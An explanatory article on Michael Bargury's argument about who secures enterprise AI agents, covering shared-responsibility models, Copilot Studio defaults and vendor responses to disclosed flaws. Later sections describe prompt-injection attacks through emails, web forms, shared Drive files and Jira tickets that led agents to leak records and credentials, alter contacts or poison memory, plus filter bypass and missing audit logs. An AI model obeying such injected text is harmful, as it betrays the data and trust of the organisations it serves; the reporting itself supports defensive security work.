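# Michael Bargury on who is responsible for securing enterprise AI agents

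## The cloud model and Bargury's 2021 version for low-code software

An enterprise AI agent uses a language model to read an organisation's data and act through its software. One agent might answer customers' emails from the sales records and then update those records. Organisations often build such agents on a platform from a vendor such as Microsoft, Salesforce or OpenAI, so the vendor and the customer both affect each agent's security. When an outsider tricks an agent into handing over data, they can dispute whether the customer's settings or the vendor's product was at fault. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, has written about this division of responsibility since 2021. He now argues that vendors leave customers to secure agents whose default settings and design make them vulnerable.

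Bargury used to work for a cloud vendor, as a senior architect in Microsoft's cloud security CTO office, according to *Michael Bargury*, his author page at Dark Reading, the security news site that ran his column. He then co-founded the security company Zenity, where he is chief technology officer. He has also led the low-code security project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and is listed first among the contributors to its *Low-Code/No-Code Top 10*. Zenity supports that project and sells security for low-code software, so he has a commercial interest in the question of who is responsible for securing it.

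A low-code platform is a tool for building applications mostly from ready-made parts, with little or no programming. A maker is an employee who builds on such a platform, often someone in finance or HR who has never written code. A connector is a ready-made link that lets an application or agent use another service or data source, such as a mailbox or a customer database. Prompt injection is text, such as a passage in an incoming email, that an agent reads as data but follows as instructions. A zero-click attack succeeds without the user doing anything wrong. Prompt injection makes such attacks possible because an agent may process a hostile email that nobody has opened.

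Bargury's argument about low-code software is relevant to agents because vendors build both on the same foundations. When OpenAI and Microsoft released tools for making custom chatbots in November 2023, Bargury (2023) pointed out in *Enterprise Generative AI Enters Its Citizen Development Era* that Microsoft, Salesforce and others had spent years building the connectors, visual editors and credential sharing that such chatbots need. He had published his division of duties for low-code applications two years earlier, and he does not appear to have published an equally full one for agents.

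### Who secures what in the cloud

Bargury started from cloud computing, in which customers run software or store data on a provider's machines. A shared responsibility model divides the security duties between provider and customer. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes Amazon responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. How much each must secure depends on what the customer buys.

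Amazon EC2 rents out virtual servers. AWS secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that splits one physical machine into many virtual ones. The customer installs security updates for the server's operating system, manages every application it puts on the server and configures the firewall. The customer is therefore responsible if an attacker gets in through a known operating system flaw that it left unpatched.

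With DynamoDB, a managed database service, AWS also runs the operating system and the database platform, so the customer has no server to patch. The customer still has to manage its data, choose among encryption options and decide who may read or change what.

With finished software, such as an email service, the provider also secures the application, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024). The customer configures the service, controls access to it and secures its own data. The provider takes on more duties as the service does more, but Microsoft lists four that customers keep under every arrangement: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones that connect to the service), accounts and access management.

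The scheme is simple in principle, but the NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does. It also warns that the division of responsibility varies by product, so customers have to check the documentation and terms of service. Cloud platforms carry out customers' instructions without anyone at the provider checking them, and the provider does not have to notice when an attacker exploits a customer's mistake.

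Configuration is the important issue here for the later dispute over agents. AWS and the NSA both make configuring the service largely the customer's job, and neither deals separately with default settings. A customer that switches off a protection is plainly at fault, but it is less clear who is at fault when the protection was off by default and nobody switched it on.

### Five layers and four kinds of component

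If the provider's share grows as the service does more, a low-code platform ought to leave the customer with very little, since it supplies nearly everything except the idea for the application. Bargury (2021), in *Addressing the Low-Code Security Elephant in the Room*, asked whether low-code was indeed one more step along that path. His answer was that it depends on the customer's choices, and to show which choices matter he split a low-code application into layers:

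- **Layer 0:** the development environment in which makers build the application. An intruder here can undo any amount of care taken elsewhere.
- **Layer 1:** the infrastructure, meaning servers, networks and operating systems.
- **Layer 2:** the runtime environment that executes the application.
- **Layer 3:** the application itself, with its business logic (the rules it applies), its components and connectors, the outside services it calls and the tools that manage identity and access.
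- **Layer 4:** the data, in the cloud or on the customer's own premises.

Bargury did not assign each layer an owner. Either the vendor or the customer can be responsible for infrastructure. Some low-code platforms can run on the customer's own servers, in which case the customer fully controls layer 1 and must secure all of it. Connections to other systems also give the customer more to secure. If an application uses the company's public cloud account, the security of that account matters too. An application that reaches data on the company's premises opens a private system to the internet, and Bargury wanted customers to restrict, encrypt and monitor any such connection to on-premises data.

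Most of the article concerns layer 3, where he distinguished four kinds of component.

| Component | Who writes it | What falls to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Native features of the platform | Vendor | The application's design and logic, its settings, protection of its data, logins and permissions, training for makers, a secure deployment environment |
| Extra widgets and connectors from the platform | Vendor | How makers configure and use them, but not their code |
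| Custom components | Customer | The code as well, under the same security process as ordinary software |
| Third-party components | Outside developers | Vetting and choosing them |

The native case leaves the customer with the least to do, and the list is already long. Bargury argued that any developer, low-code or traditional, has to think about the items on it, and that the platform handles everything else. Third-party components require a different sort of work. He wanted customers to ask whether they can inspect the source code, how often the developer updates it, whether the developer has a good reputation and whether the component depends on another service. He also wanted them to ask whether the vendor checks the components in its marketplace, but he did not say that vendors have a duty to do so.

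### The database connector

Bargury's example of a database connector shows how a customer can keep a security duty even when the vendor wrote all the connector's code. Most low-code platforms offer a connector for databases that use SQL, the standard language for querying and changing stored records. He and his colleagues looked at some common ones and found that they offered several ways to access the database. Some were strict and gave the developer little freedom, while others were more flexible but less safe.

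Suppose a maker in HR builds a form that looks up employees by name. A strict method typically treats whatever the user types only as a name. A flexible one may let the maker write the query as text with a gap that the application fills with the user's entry. A user who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the query. This is SQL injection, and Bargury wrote that an attacker might use it to access data they have no right to see, alter that data, and perhaps even run commands on the database server.

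The connector works as documented, so the vendor has no bug to fix. The maker picked the wrong method, and under Bargury's 2021 rule the customer is responsible for how its makers use a component. One objection is that a maker in HR has no particular reason to know what SQL injection is, and the vendor knew who its users would be when it gave them the flexible method. Bargury did not press that objection in 2021, nor did he ask vendors to hide the risky method or make the strict one the default.

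The example applies fairly directly to agents. Prompt injection closely resembles SQL injection because in both, a system treats a stranger's text as a command when it should treat it as data. With prompt injection, too, a vendor can say that its product worked as designed and that the customer chose how to use it.

### The verdict and its weight on the customer

After going through the layers, Bargury concluded that there was no simple way to divide responsibility between provider and customer across the low-code stack. He also rejected his starting premise that low-code was the next stage of cloud computing, in which the provider takes over one more layer. He argued that customers should see it as a new way of making software, and that the applications would contain bugs, design flaws and bad settings like any other software. However much control customers give up, he told them, "you are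 still the owner of your application and its data", and they remain responsible for making the application secure.

That puts more responsibility on customers than his later criticism of vendors might suggest. The 2021 article mostly leaves the vendor with whatever is not on the customer's list. Misconfiguration is on that list without qualification, although the settings Microsoft chose for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, later became one of his main complaints. The audience may partly explain this, since Dark Reading's readers work largely in corporate security and can act on advice about their own applications more easily than on a complaint about Microsoft. But the article reads as though he really thought the customer's share was larger.

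### Makers, security teams and vendors

In 2021 Bargury addressed the customer as a single party. In his columns over the next two years, he split the customer into makers, who make decisions about the applications they build, and security teams, who have to make those decisions safe. In *Generative AI Empowers Users but Challenges Security* (2023), he wrote that makers already decide where data is stored, how applications process it and who can see it, and that they are bound to make mistakes without guidance. He doubted that a ban on their applications would last, given the gains in productivity. He preferred automated guardrails that handle security problems in the background.

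A case from Bargury's *3 Ways No-Code Developers Can Shoot Themselves in the Foot* (2022) illustrates the two roles. An HR employee at a large IT company used Microsoft's Power Platform to build an application for a charity drive, and colleagues entered their credit card details into it. The application stored the numbers as plain text in the platform's default environment, where every employee, supplier and contractor with an account in the company's directory could access them. A member of the security team noticed while signing up to donate, and the company cleaned the database and repaired the application. Bargury concluded that security teams must teach makers their new responsibilities as developers and add guardrails and monitoring to keep honest mistakes from causing leaks. He did not discuss whether Microsoft should have made the default environment less open. In *No One Wants to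 Be Governed, Everyone Wants to Be Helped* (2023), he went further in easing the burden on makers, suggesting that a central security team could help them with configuration and permissions.

Bargury was almost as lenient with vendors when their design caused the problem. Low-code applications often run on their maker's login, which the platform stores and reuses for everyone who opens the application. On some platforms, a checkbox shares that access with the whole organisation. On others, sharing an application also shares its database connection, so a colleague who should only be able to file an expense claim can reach everyone's claims. In *Credential Sharing as a Service* (2022), Bargury explained that vendors had built this deliberately, so that makers would not have to wait for permissions. Yet he held that platforms "cannot be expected to resolve security concerns on their own", and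 told security teams to find the settings that limit sharing.

Bargury had described a problem with this position two months earlier, in *Why So Many Security Experts Are Concerned About Low-Code/No-Code Apps* (2022). Customers must do their part under the shared responsibility model, he wrote, but most platforms gave administrators little or no way to see what makers had built. Some let makers keep applications in private folders, where administrators could see only how many there were. Customers cannot secure applications they cannot see, and only the vendor can make them visible. He also judged low-code vendors less mature than the big cloud providers, and said they were only beginning to get used to running systems that businesses depend on.

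By August 2023, Bargury was asking more of vendors. In the closing slides of *All You Need Is Guest*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Bargury (2023) told customers to own their side of the model, but added that "Platforms have to step up" and that vendors need to own the code running on their platforms. A slide is limited evidence of his position, and this one can be read in two ways. It may only restate the 2021 rule that vendors answer for the components they write. Or it may mean that when a platform turns a maker's drag-and-drop choices into running code, the vendor should answer for flaws in that code too, which would relieve customers of considerable responsibility. Either way, he left questions about oversharing, outside access and faulty business logic to customers. He also asked the audience who owns security for applications that business users build, but did not answer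 the question.

Agents made it harder for customers to see what their applications were doing. That November, Bargury wrote that the assistants makers could build in Copilot Studio acted under their users' identities, so the logs did not distinguish a person's actions from the assistant's. The assistants also ran inside the customer's own Microsoft 365 environment, where blocking them at the network was no use. In 2021 he had told customers to keep full visibility of their applications, but the product he now described did not give them that visibility. He still addressed his advice to security leaders, who could either bring the new makers into the security programme or hope for the best.

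## Microsoft Copilot Studio and the settings left to customers

In August 2024, nine months after that column, Bargury gave a Black Hat talk on Copilot Studio. He still had plenty of advice for customers, but he now also blamed Microsoft's choices.

Microsoft sells Copilot Studio as a fully managed service, running the infrastructure while the customer's makers assemble agents in a graphical interface. A maker first gives the agent knowledge to answer from, such as a public website, uploaded files or a site on SharePoint, where many companies keep shared documents. The maker can then add actions, which let the agent send an email or change a record through a connector, and picks the channels where people reach the agent, such as Teams, a website or Facebook. If the maker switches on a generative option, the language model selects which actions to take in response to a message. By July 2024,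 50,000 organisations had used the product, according to Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024).

### The promise of security by default

In the abstract for his 2024 Black Hat talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot*, Bargury described Copilot Studio's promise that anyone can build a secure agent because every agent will be secure by default. He argued that "insecure defaults", plugins with too many permissions and "wishful design thinking" made leaks likely.

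Two early defaults mattered most. Many agents answered anyone on the internet without a login. Agents could also carry their maker's credentials, as low-code applications often did. Bargury wrote in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for 15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024) that this was the default "for many months". An agent with both settings lets a stranger act as the employee who built it. The risk is smaller if a public agent has access only to public information, or if only colleagues can use an agent that carries its maker's credentials.

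The Daily Telegraph (2024) quoted Bargury in September as saying "All of the defaults are insecure", but that was too strong by then. According to his own Black Hat slides, Microsoft had already made a Teams login the default, although he complained that the interface practically encouraged makers to change it.

Bargury's slides explain how each of his fifteen issues arises, so the issues can be roughly sorted by who could have prevented them, though he did not sort them that way himself.

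| Who could have prevented it | Issues on Bargury's list | How they arise |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly Microsoft | Unexpected execution paths; unexpected paths and operations; destructive actions; out-of-scope access; unintended data access | The model picks which prepared conversation or action to run. By default, the agent did not ask users to confirm destructive actions, and it worked out from their messages which data table to open. |
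| Mainly the maker | Untrusted input; leaks from uploaded files; oversharing of internal data; data leaving the organisation's compliance and geographic boundaries; hard-coded credentials | The maker picks the sources, uploads files that may hold hidden metadata, accepts a notice about where data will go, or leaves a password in a connection. |
| Microsoft, the maker or an administrator | Leaks through shared credentials; overly broad channels; chat without login; sharing ownership with colleagues; sharing ownership with guests | Microsoft sets the default, the maker can change it, and an administrator can forbid some of the options. |

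Some of these placements are debatable. A maker could have ticked the box that makes an agent ask for confirmation, and Microsoft decided that a link to a SharePoint page would include every page beneath it.

### One agent, step by step

Bargury used the example of Jill, who works in finance and wants an agent to answer the questions her colleagues keep asking. Suppose she builds it in Copilot Studio's first months from a SharePoint folder of expense rules, which also has a subfolder of salary figures.

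Jill starts by choosing the folder to link. Microsoft designed the link so that the agent can read everything beneath that folder, including files added later. An administrator can now prevent this with Microsoft's data policies, which can block SharePoint as a source or restrict it to approved sites.

The agent then needs an identity to open the files. Microsoft's default was Jill's own, so she did not have to choose one. Administrators had no dedicated setting to prevent this. Microsoft announced one only in 2025, in a notice that the site itelio republished.

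Microsoft's early default let people chat without logging in, and Jill didn't change it. By August 2024, an administrator could forbid this by turning off a single option.

Finally, Jill publishes the agent to a web page so that colleagues can find it easily. That was her decision, and by August 2024 an administrator could block that channel too.

Anyone who finds the page can now ask what a particular employee earns, and the agent will look it up using Jill's identity. Few people in finance would think of her two decisions, about the folder and the web page, as security decisions. Microsoft's defaults gave the agent her identity and let strangers use it. If Jill built the same agent today, she would have to change both settings herself and would see a warning about each, so it would be much harder to blame Microsoft.

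### Open agents and Microsoft's repairs

Bargury told Dark Reading that his team had searched the web for open Copilot Studio agents and found tens of thousands. That figure does not measure leaks, because many companies want a public agent on their website. His abstract lists sensitive data and corporate credentials among the findings from thousands of accessible agents, but does not give the number of agents that leaked. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy* relayed Zenity's estimates that a large US company had about 3,000 such bots and that 63% of them were discoverable online. The magazine inferred that each company had about 2,000 bots ready to give out confidential information, but a discoverable bot may not have access to any.

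Microsoft fixed the issues Bargury reported and gave administrators new controls, including one to stop makers from creating public agents. But PC Gamer reported that the new login default did not apply to agents built before the change, which stayed open until someone altered or removed them. Microsoft replied publicly that the techniques required an earlier compromise or social engineering, which is hard to reconcile with an agent that answers anyone with the link.

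Bargury first advised customers to attack their own environment with a free tool from his team. He also wanted them to make secure choices easy for makers, require login for chat, close channels that reach outside the company and monitor the audit logs.

The settings he recommended belong to a Power Platform feature called data loss prevention. Bargury argued that it is a governance tool, a list of platform features that an administrator can turn off, and "not a security mechanism." He said it was very easy to bypass. Blocking the Facebook channel, for instance, closes one route to an agent without checking what the agent tells people who reach it another way. His advice still relied on the feature because those were the settings Microsoft provided. Until early 2025, customers also had to opt in through a command-line tool before Copilot Studio would enforce their policies. Microsoft (2025)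 then removed that step.

Bargury expected Microsoft to keep giving administrators more control. But he told Dark Reading that the company was in a difficult position because it had to balance productivity with security, and added, "And we know where the balance ends."

### Safe defaults that makers can undo

Microsoft has since changed the main defaults Bargury criticised. It now states in its documentation that "by default, agents are secure." A new agent requires a Microsoft login, uses the credentials of the person chatting with it and is closed to other users until its maker shares it. The maker can reverse all three settings, and Copilot Studio displays a warning before publication.

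The organisation-wide settings are looser. By default, makers can put their own credentials into agents. They can also use every connector, according to Microsoft's *Configure Copilot Studio Data Policies for Agent Capabilities*, which warns that without data policies an organisation depends entirely on human reviewers to catch unauthorised capabilities. Each new agent therefore starts out safe, but the customer has to stop makers from undoing that. Microsoft calls organisational data "the most important asset that administrators are responsible for safeguarding" and tells them to control which knowledge sources makers can use.

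Microsoft first planned to release one of the tools this requires, a control that lets administrators block maker credentials, in the autumn of 2025. In a later notice, which itelio also republished, Microsoft moved general availability to 25 August 2026 and left the control off by default. Blocking maker credentials stops agents that run on a schedule or react to an event such as an incoming email, because no user is present to log in.

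Older agents remain a problem because the newer controls apply to them unevenly. A login control still in preview in June 2026 does cover agents already in use, and any that break the new rule stop responding. *The Admin Control That Closes the Door Before "Hello"*, a Microsoft blog post from that month, advised administrators to count the agents the control would break before switching it on. Limits on sharing are weaker, because they don't apply to people who already have access or to agents that require no login. Classic chatbots, an older type, still start without a login, according to Microsoft's page on authentication. According to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), customers must rebuild agents from before 18 March 2026 to get Microsoft's new agent-specific identity controls.

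Microsoft (2026) listed ten misconfigurations that it still sees at customers, including agents that don't require a login and agents that run with their maker's credentials. Its example is a help desk agent that someone in support connects to internal customer tables and publishes without requiring a login, assuming that only colleagues will use it. This agent has more than half of the ten misconfigurations, and Microsoft noted that security teams rarely get any signal when someone creates an agent like it.

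Microsoft attributes such gaps to small, well-intentioned choices by customers. Yet in the same post, it says one reason makers use their own credentials is that "it is the default setting of certain tools". A few lines later, it describes end users' credentials as the default in Copilot Studio. Both statements could be true if the defaults differ by tool, but a maker in the support team is unlikely to know each tool's default.

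### The customer-service replica

Requiring users to log in to chat does not protect an agent that acts on incoming emails. The consultancy McKinsey used Copilot Studio to build one such agent for customer service, which Microsoft showcased on its YouTube channel. Zenity's researchers built a simplified replica and described their attack on it in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*. Any email to the replica's inbox could trigger it. It read the email, looked up the customer and forwarded the request to the right representative, using a file of account owners and its access to customer records in Salesforce.

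In a zero-click attack, the researchers used prompt injection to make the replica email them the whole account file, which held only about ten rows, and then customer records from Salesforce. The second email contained dozens of records, as many as would fit. Bargury's newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, called this the company's entire customer database. That is more than the researchers showed, although an attacker could presumably have obtained more records by sending more emails.

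Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports, because too many exaggerate to promote the company behind them, but it takes Zenity's seriously because Microsoft did. Zenity reported the attack on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000.

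Zenity confirmed that its original emails no longer worked, and its tests suggested that Microsoft had mainly added a filter to recognise malicious text. Bargury thought an attacker could get around the filter by rewording the same instructions, according to SC Media's *Black Hat* (2025). Later evidence from Tenable, another security company, supports him. Its *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes how a simple prompt injection made a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card data and book a trip for $0.

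Bargury's team also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet in 2025, far fewer than the tens of thousands found a year earlier. Microsoft's safer login default may explain some of the drop, but the two scans may also have counted different things. Neither number measures how many agents an attacker could have hijacked.

It is harder to say who was responsible for the replica's weakness than for Jill's open agent. Zenity Labs told customers to specify which addresses may trigger an agent, and criticised McKinsey for accepting email from anyone. This is sound advice for an internal mailbox, but a customer-service agent has to read messages from strangers. Microsoft had also presented this design as a model for others. A customer could still limit the damage, and Microsoft now recommends restricting what agents may do with email and having a person approve risky actions.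 Approval would slow the agent, though, and its speed is what makes it worth having. Office 365 for IT Pros held Microsoft responsible for dealing with the injection itself, since other companies' security products can work only with the data and interfaces that Microsoft makes available.

### Missing audit logs

The same dependence affects monitoring, which Bargury had told customers to do in 2024. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Studio recorded administrative actions by default. In late August 2025, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog changed settings on a test agent, waited a day and found no record of four kinds of documented action: changing the agent's login, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. They reported the results in Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026).

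Someone with access to an editor's account could therefore have removed an agent's login, turned off its conversation log, published the new version and questioned it anonymously. The customer's security team would have had no record of the changes or the conversation. Datadog Security Labs did not report that anyone had done this. A customer who followed Bargury's advice and checked the logs every day would still have missed the removal of a login, and no customer setting could have fixed that.

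Microsoft rated the gap "important" and fixed it by early October 2025. In November, Datadog found that two of the four events, changes to the login and changes to conversation logging, were again missing from the logs or appearing only occasionally. Microsoft worked on another fix, then told Datadog on 2 March 2026 that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog still saw the fault when it published eight days later, so customers who rely on those two events need to test whether their own logs record them.

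## How Salesforce, OpenAI and Cursor answered the 2025 reports

The attack on the McKinsey replica was one of several that Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat, a threat researcher at Zenity, presented at Black Hat in August 2025. Their team had also hijacked Salesforce's Einstein, OpenAI's ChatGPT, the code editor Cursor, Google's Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Bargury opened the talk by asking whether anything had improved in a year. He answered that things had changed, "but they're not better," according to mbgsec's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025), a copy of SC Media's report with Bargury's own comments.

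The team had reported similar problems to several companies, so readers can compare whom each one expected to act. Bargury gave his account in his talk *Pwn the Enterprise*. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* added statements that Salesforce and Google made after the talk.

| Product | Vulnerable customers | Effect | Vendor's reply | Outcome |
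|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Einstein | Those who had enabled an action from Salesforce's library and took support requests through a public form | Customers' messages went to the attacker | Engineers were working on a fix, with no date | Report closed; Salesforce later said it had fixed the issue on 11 July 2025 |
| ChatGPT | Anyone who had connected Google Drive | Theft of data from Drive and control of later conversations | A $1,111 bounty | OpenAI blocked the injection |
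| Cursor with Jira | Developers whose Jira accepted tickets from outsiders | Theft of credentials from the developer's machine | A known issue; users should review what they connect | Report closed |
| Google Gemini | Every user | False information in Gemini's answers | New layers of defence, announced after the talk | Report closed; Google later said it had fixed "this type of issue" |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Every user | Phishing links in Copilot's answers | None published by Bargury | Report closed |

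An attacker could make Gemini give the attacker's bank details to a user who asked for a supplier's. Microsoft 365 Copilot was still vulnerable to an attack that Bargury's team had demonstrated a year earlier.

### Salesforce's undated fix

Salesforce can automatically turn submissions from a company's website support form into cases, and Bargury's team found hundreds of these forms. An attacker could submit a case containing a prompt injection, which would take effect when a sales representative asked Einstein about open cases. In the demonstration, Einstein then changed the email address of every contact in the company's records. Messages between the company and its customers would then pass through the server of the attacker, who could read or alter them.

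The vulnerable customers had put a form meant for the internet online and enabled an action from Salesforce's own library. Under Bargury's 2021 rule, Salesforce was responsible for the action's code and the customer for how it used the action. That rule does little to clarify who was responsible here, since the action worked as Salesforce designed it and the customer used it as Salesforce intended. The maker of the HR form in Bargury's database example could have picked a safer method, but Bargury mentions no safer version of the Einstein action, so a customer's main choice was whether to enable it.

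Salesforce told Zenity that its engineers already knew about the problem and were working on it, but that it "does not provide timelines for the fix", and closed the case. Salesforce later told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July, almost four weeks before the talk. Bargury's newsletter still listed the Salesforce report as closed, although it listed the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio reports as fixed. Salesforce had apparently fixed the flaw without telling Zenity, and customers deciding whether to switch the action off would have had even less information.

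### A layperson's protection against a shared file

Bargury wrote of the ChatGPT attack that "a layperson has no way to protect themselves." The attacker needed only the victim's email address, which is enough to share a file with someone on Google Drive. Once ChatGPT processed the file, it searched the victim's Drive for API keys, the passwords that programs use to log in to other services, and sent them to the attacker with no visible sign on the screen. The usual advice to office workers, to use strong passwords and not to click on links from strangers, does not prevent this.

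The attacker could also alter ChatGPT's memory, the notes it keeps from one conversation to the next. In one demonstration, the altered ChatGPT recommended a malicious code library to a user who asked for programming help. Deleting the original file might not have undone this, because the attacker's influence carried over into new conversations.

"No way" is slightly too strong. SecurityWeek describes the victim asking ChatGPT to process the planted file, so someone who noticed an unfamiliar document could have left it alone. Disconnecting Google Drive would also have worked, though users would have lost the feature. But people connect Drive so that ChatGPT can read their documents, and few would suspect that asking for a summary could be dangerous. OpenAI treated fixing the problem as its own responsibility.

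### Cursor's advice to its users

Of the three companies, Cursor said most clearly that the user should act. Its agent writes and edits code, and developers can connect it to other services through MCP servers, which are connectors built to a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. One of these servers gives Cursor access to Jira, where many software teams track tasks and reported bugs.

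Some companies automatically turn emails to a support address into Jira tickets, so an outsider could put text into their Jira by sending an email. Zenity found hundreds of such addresses. When a developer asked Cursor to search the tickets, the emailed text hijacked the agent, which collected credentials from the developer's machine and sent them to the attacker.

Cursor replied that this was a known issue and that MCP servers connected to untrusted data "present a serious risk to users." It recommended that users review each server before installing it and connect only those that access trusted content. It also suggested a feature that keeps chosen files away from the agent.

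This reply has some merit. Cursor did not set up the company's support mailbox and cannot know whether outsiders can write to a particular Jira instance. But the developer may not know either. A developer who reviewed the server would see a connector to a tool that the whole team uses every day. The danger comes from an automation that someone in customer support may have set up years before. To follow Cursor's advice, the developer would have to trace where the text in every connected system comes from. A security team could perhaps do that for the whole company, if it knew which systems each developer had connected.

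Cursor's suggestion about files is more practical but may not go far enough. Cursor said it could limit leaks of secrets "stored in a repository" (a project's collection of code). Bargury described an agent that harvested credentials from the developer's machine, and those could include secrets kept outside the repository.

### The claim that vendors called it intended

In its press release on the talk, Zenity (2025) wrote that "multiple vendors declined to address the vulnerabilities, citing them as intended functionality," but it did not name the vendors. If Zenity's account is right, those vendors took the most uncompromising position available to them, because calling the behavior intended leaves customers to deal with the consequences.

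The press release is weak evidence that any particular vendor defended the behaviour as intended. None of the replies that Bargury or SecurityWeek published does so. Salesforce promised a fix. Cursor came closest when it acknowledged a serious risk and told users how to reduce it, but it did not call the behaviour intended. By elimination, Zenity may have meant Google, and Microsoft in its reply about Microsoft 365 Copilot, but Bargury recorded only that both reports were closed and that more than 90 days had passed. SecurityWeek reported a milder claim from Zenity, that vendors had marked everything except the ChatGPT and Copilot Studio flaws "won't fix". Salesforce and Google both contradicted that after the talk.

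Google objected on other grounds, telling SecurityWeek that prompt injection was mostly a subject of academic research into hypothetical attacks and that adversaries rarely used it in practice. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kilger, claimed in the press release that attackers were "already exploiting these systems in production", but the release gave no example. Google had the stronger case in August 2025. Still, the rarity of attacks affects how urgently a weakness needs fixing and has little bearing on whether the vendor or the customer should fix it.

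### A blocked injection and a remaining weakness

When Bargury described ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "fixed", he meant only that the injection his team had used no longer worked. Salesforce was similarly careful in its wording, telling SecurityWeek that it had fixed "the specific issue".

If a vendor filters out one injection, the next attacker can reword it, as Bargury warned about Microsoft's filter for Copilot Studio. The agent is still vulnerable because it reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send data out. Removing any one of these abilities stops this kind of theft however the attacker words the injection, but it also removes something the customer wanted.

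In a third kind of repair, between those two, the vendor closes one of the routes by which data can leave. This holds up better than a filter because it doesn't depend on recognising hostile text. But it protects only that route, and Salesforce's experience over the following year shows how much that limitation matters.

On 28 July 2025, 17 days after the date Salesforce gave for the Einstein fix, the security company Noma reported another flaw to Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) wrote that it affected any organisation using Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, with a public form for sales enquiries. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on the industry's standard severity scale. Salesforce responded by restricting agents to a list of trusted web addresses. Customers also had to act, and SC Media reported that Salesforce urged them to put the list into effect immediately.

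### Capsule Security and the word "configuration"

The next reports came from Capsule Security, not Bargury. Capsule, a start-up that also sells protection for AI agents, published its findings on the day it announced $7 million in funding. One finding concerned Agentforce and the other Copilot Studio, although some headlines said only "Copilot". Both involved public forms.

In the Agentforce case, an attacker filled in a sales enquiry form and waited for an employee to ask the agent to review it. The agent then emailed customer records to the attacker, and the employee saw no sign that any data had left. Restricting web addresses made no difference, because the agent sent the data by email, which it had permission to do. Capsule's chief executive, Naor Paz, said his team never reached a limit on how many records the agent would leak.

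According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the leak "configuration-specific". It pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. Under the cloud model this is a reasonable answer, since a customer who had turned the setting on could have stopped the email.

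Capsule blamed insecure defaults instead, and Paz also criticized the setting itself. "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent," he told VentureBeat, whose report survives in a repost, diyhaven858's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). He overstated the drawback, because a company could require approval only for emails to outsiders and let the agent do everything else alone. His complaint about the default was stronger, since a customer who had never heard of prompt injection would have had no reason to look for the setting.

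Salesforce soon gave way on that point. Claw Times, summarising a VentureBeat update, reported that Salesforce had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents now ask for human confirmation by default before they act by email. Even if the leak depended on configuration, Salesforce was able to fix it for every customer at once by changing the default.

Microsoft treated the Copilot Studio finding as a flaw in its product. A comment typed into a SharePoint form could make an agent email out customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Capsule found the problem on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, and customers didn't have to install or change anything. Microsoft also gave the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection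 in a platform for building agents.

The number matters because customers can learn from it that there was a flaw and that they may need to check whether anyone used it. VentureBeat advised companies to search their records from the seven weeks before the patch. They could not rely on alerts from that period. Microsoft's safety system had flagged Capsule's request as suspicious, but the data still left. Data loss prevention tools raised no alarm because the agent used an ordinary Outlook action. Claw Times concluded that the patch had failed because the data left despite the flag, but neither VentureBeat nor CSO Online says the test took place after the patch.

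Even so, the notice gave little detail. The entry reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) dates from 22 January and describes an exposure of sensitive information without mentioning prompt injection or forms. Customers did not get the details until April. When Capsule published, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory for the Agentforce flaw. "If vendors call them configuration issues, CISOs carry the risk alone," VentureBeat wrote, referring to chief information security officers, the executives responsible for a company's security.

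### Later flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Two months after Capsule's disclosure, Zenity's researchers reported another way to steal data from Agentforce through the sales enquiry form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) described how the attack bypassed the trusted-address control that Salesforce had strengthened after Noma's report. The data did not leave by email, so the new confirmation step would presumably not have stopped the attack either. Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August 2026.

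Zenity's researchers noted that the risk is not specific to Agentforce. In an earlier post on such attacks, Zenity had argued that these risks "cannot be patched away completely" and that organisations therefore need a separate security layer around their agents, a kind of product Zenity sells. The series of Agentforce flaws supports the claim about patching. But a separate layer would give customers another product to buy and manage, which is in tension with Bargury's complaint that vendors leave customers too much to do.

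Microsoft 365 Copilot has followed a similar course. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) published three new zero-click attacks on it in *ReLeak*, written for the security company Cato Networks. An email the victim never opened could start each one. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Microsoft had patched all three and that Cato knew of no affected customers. The same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and said that "too little progress has been made" since.

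## Where Bargury would draw the line, and the case against him

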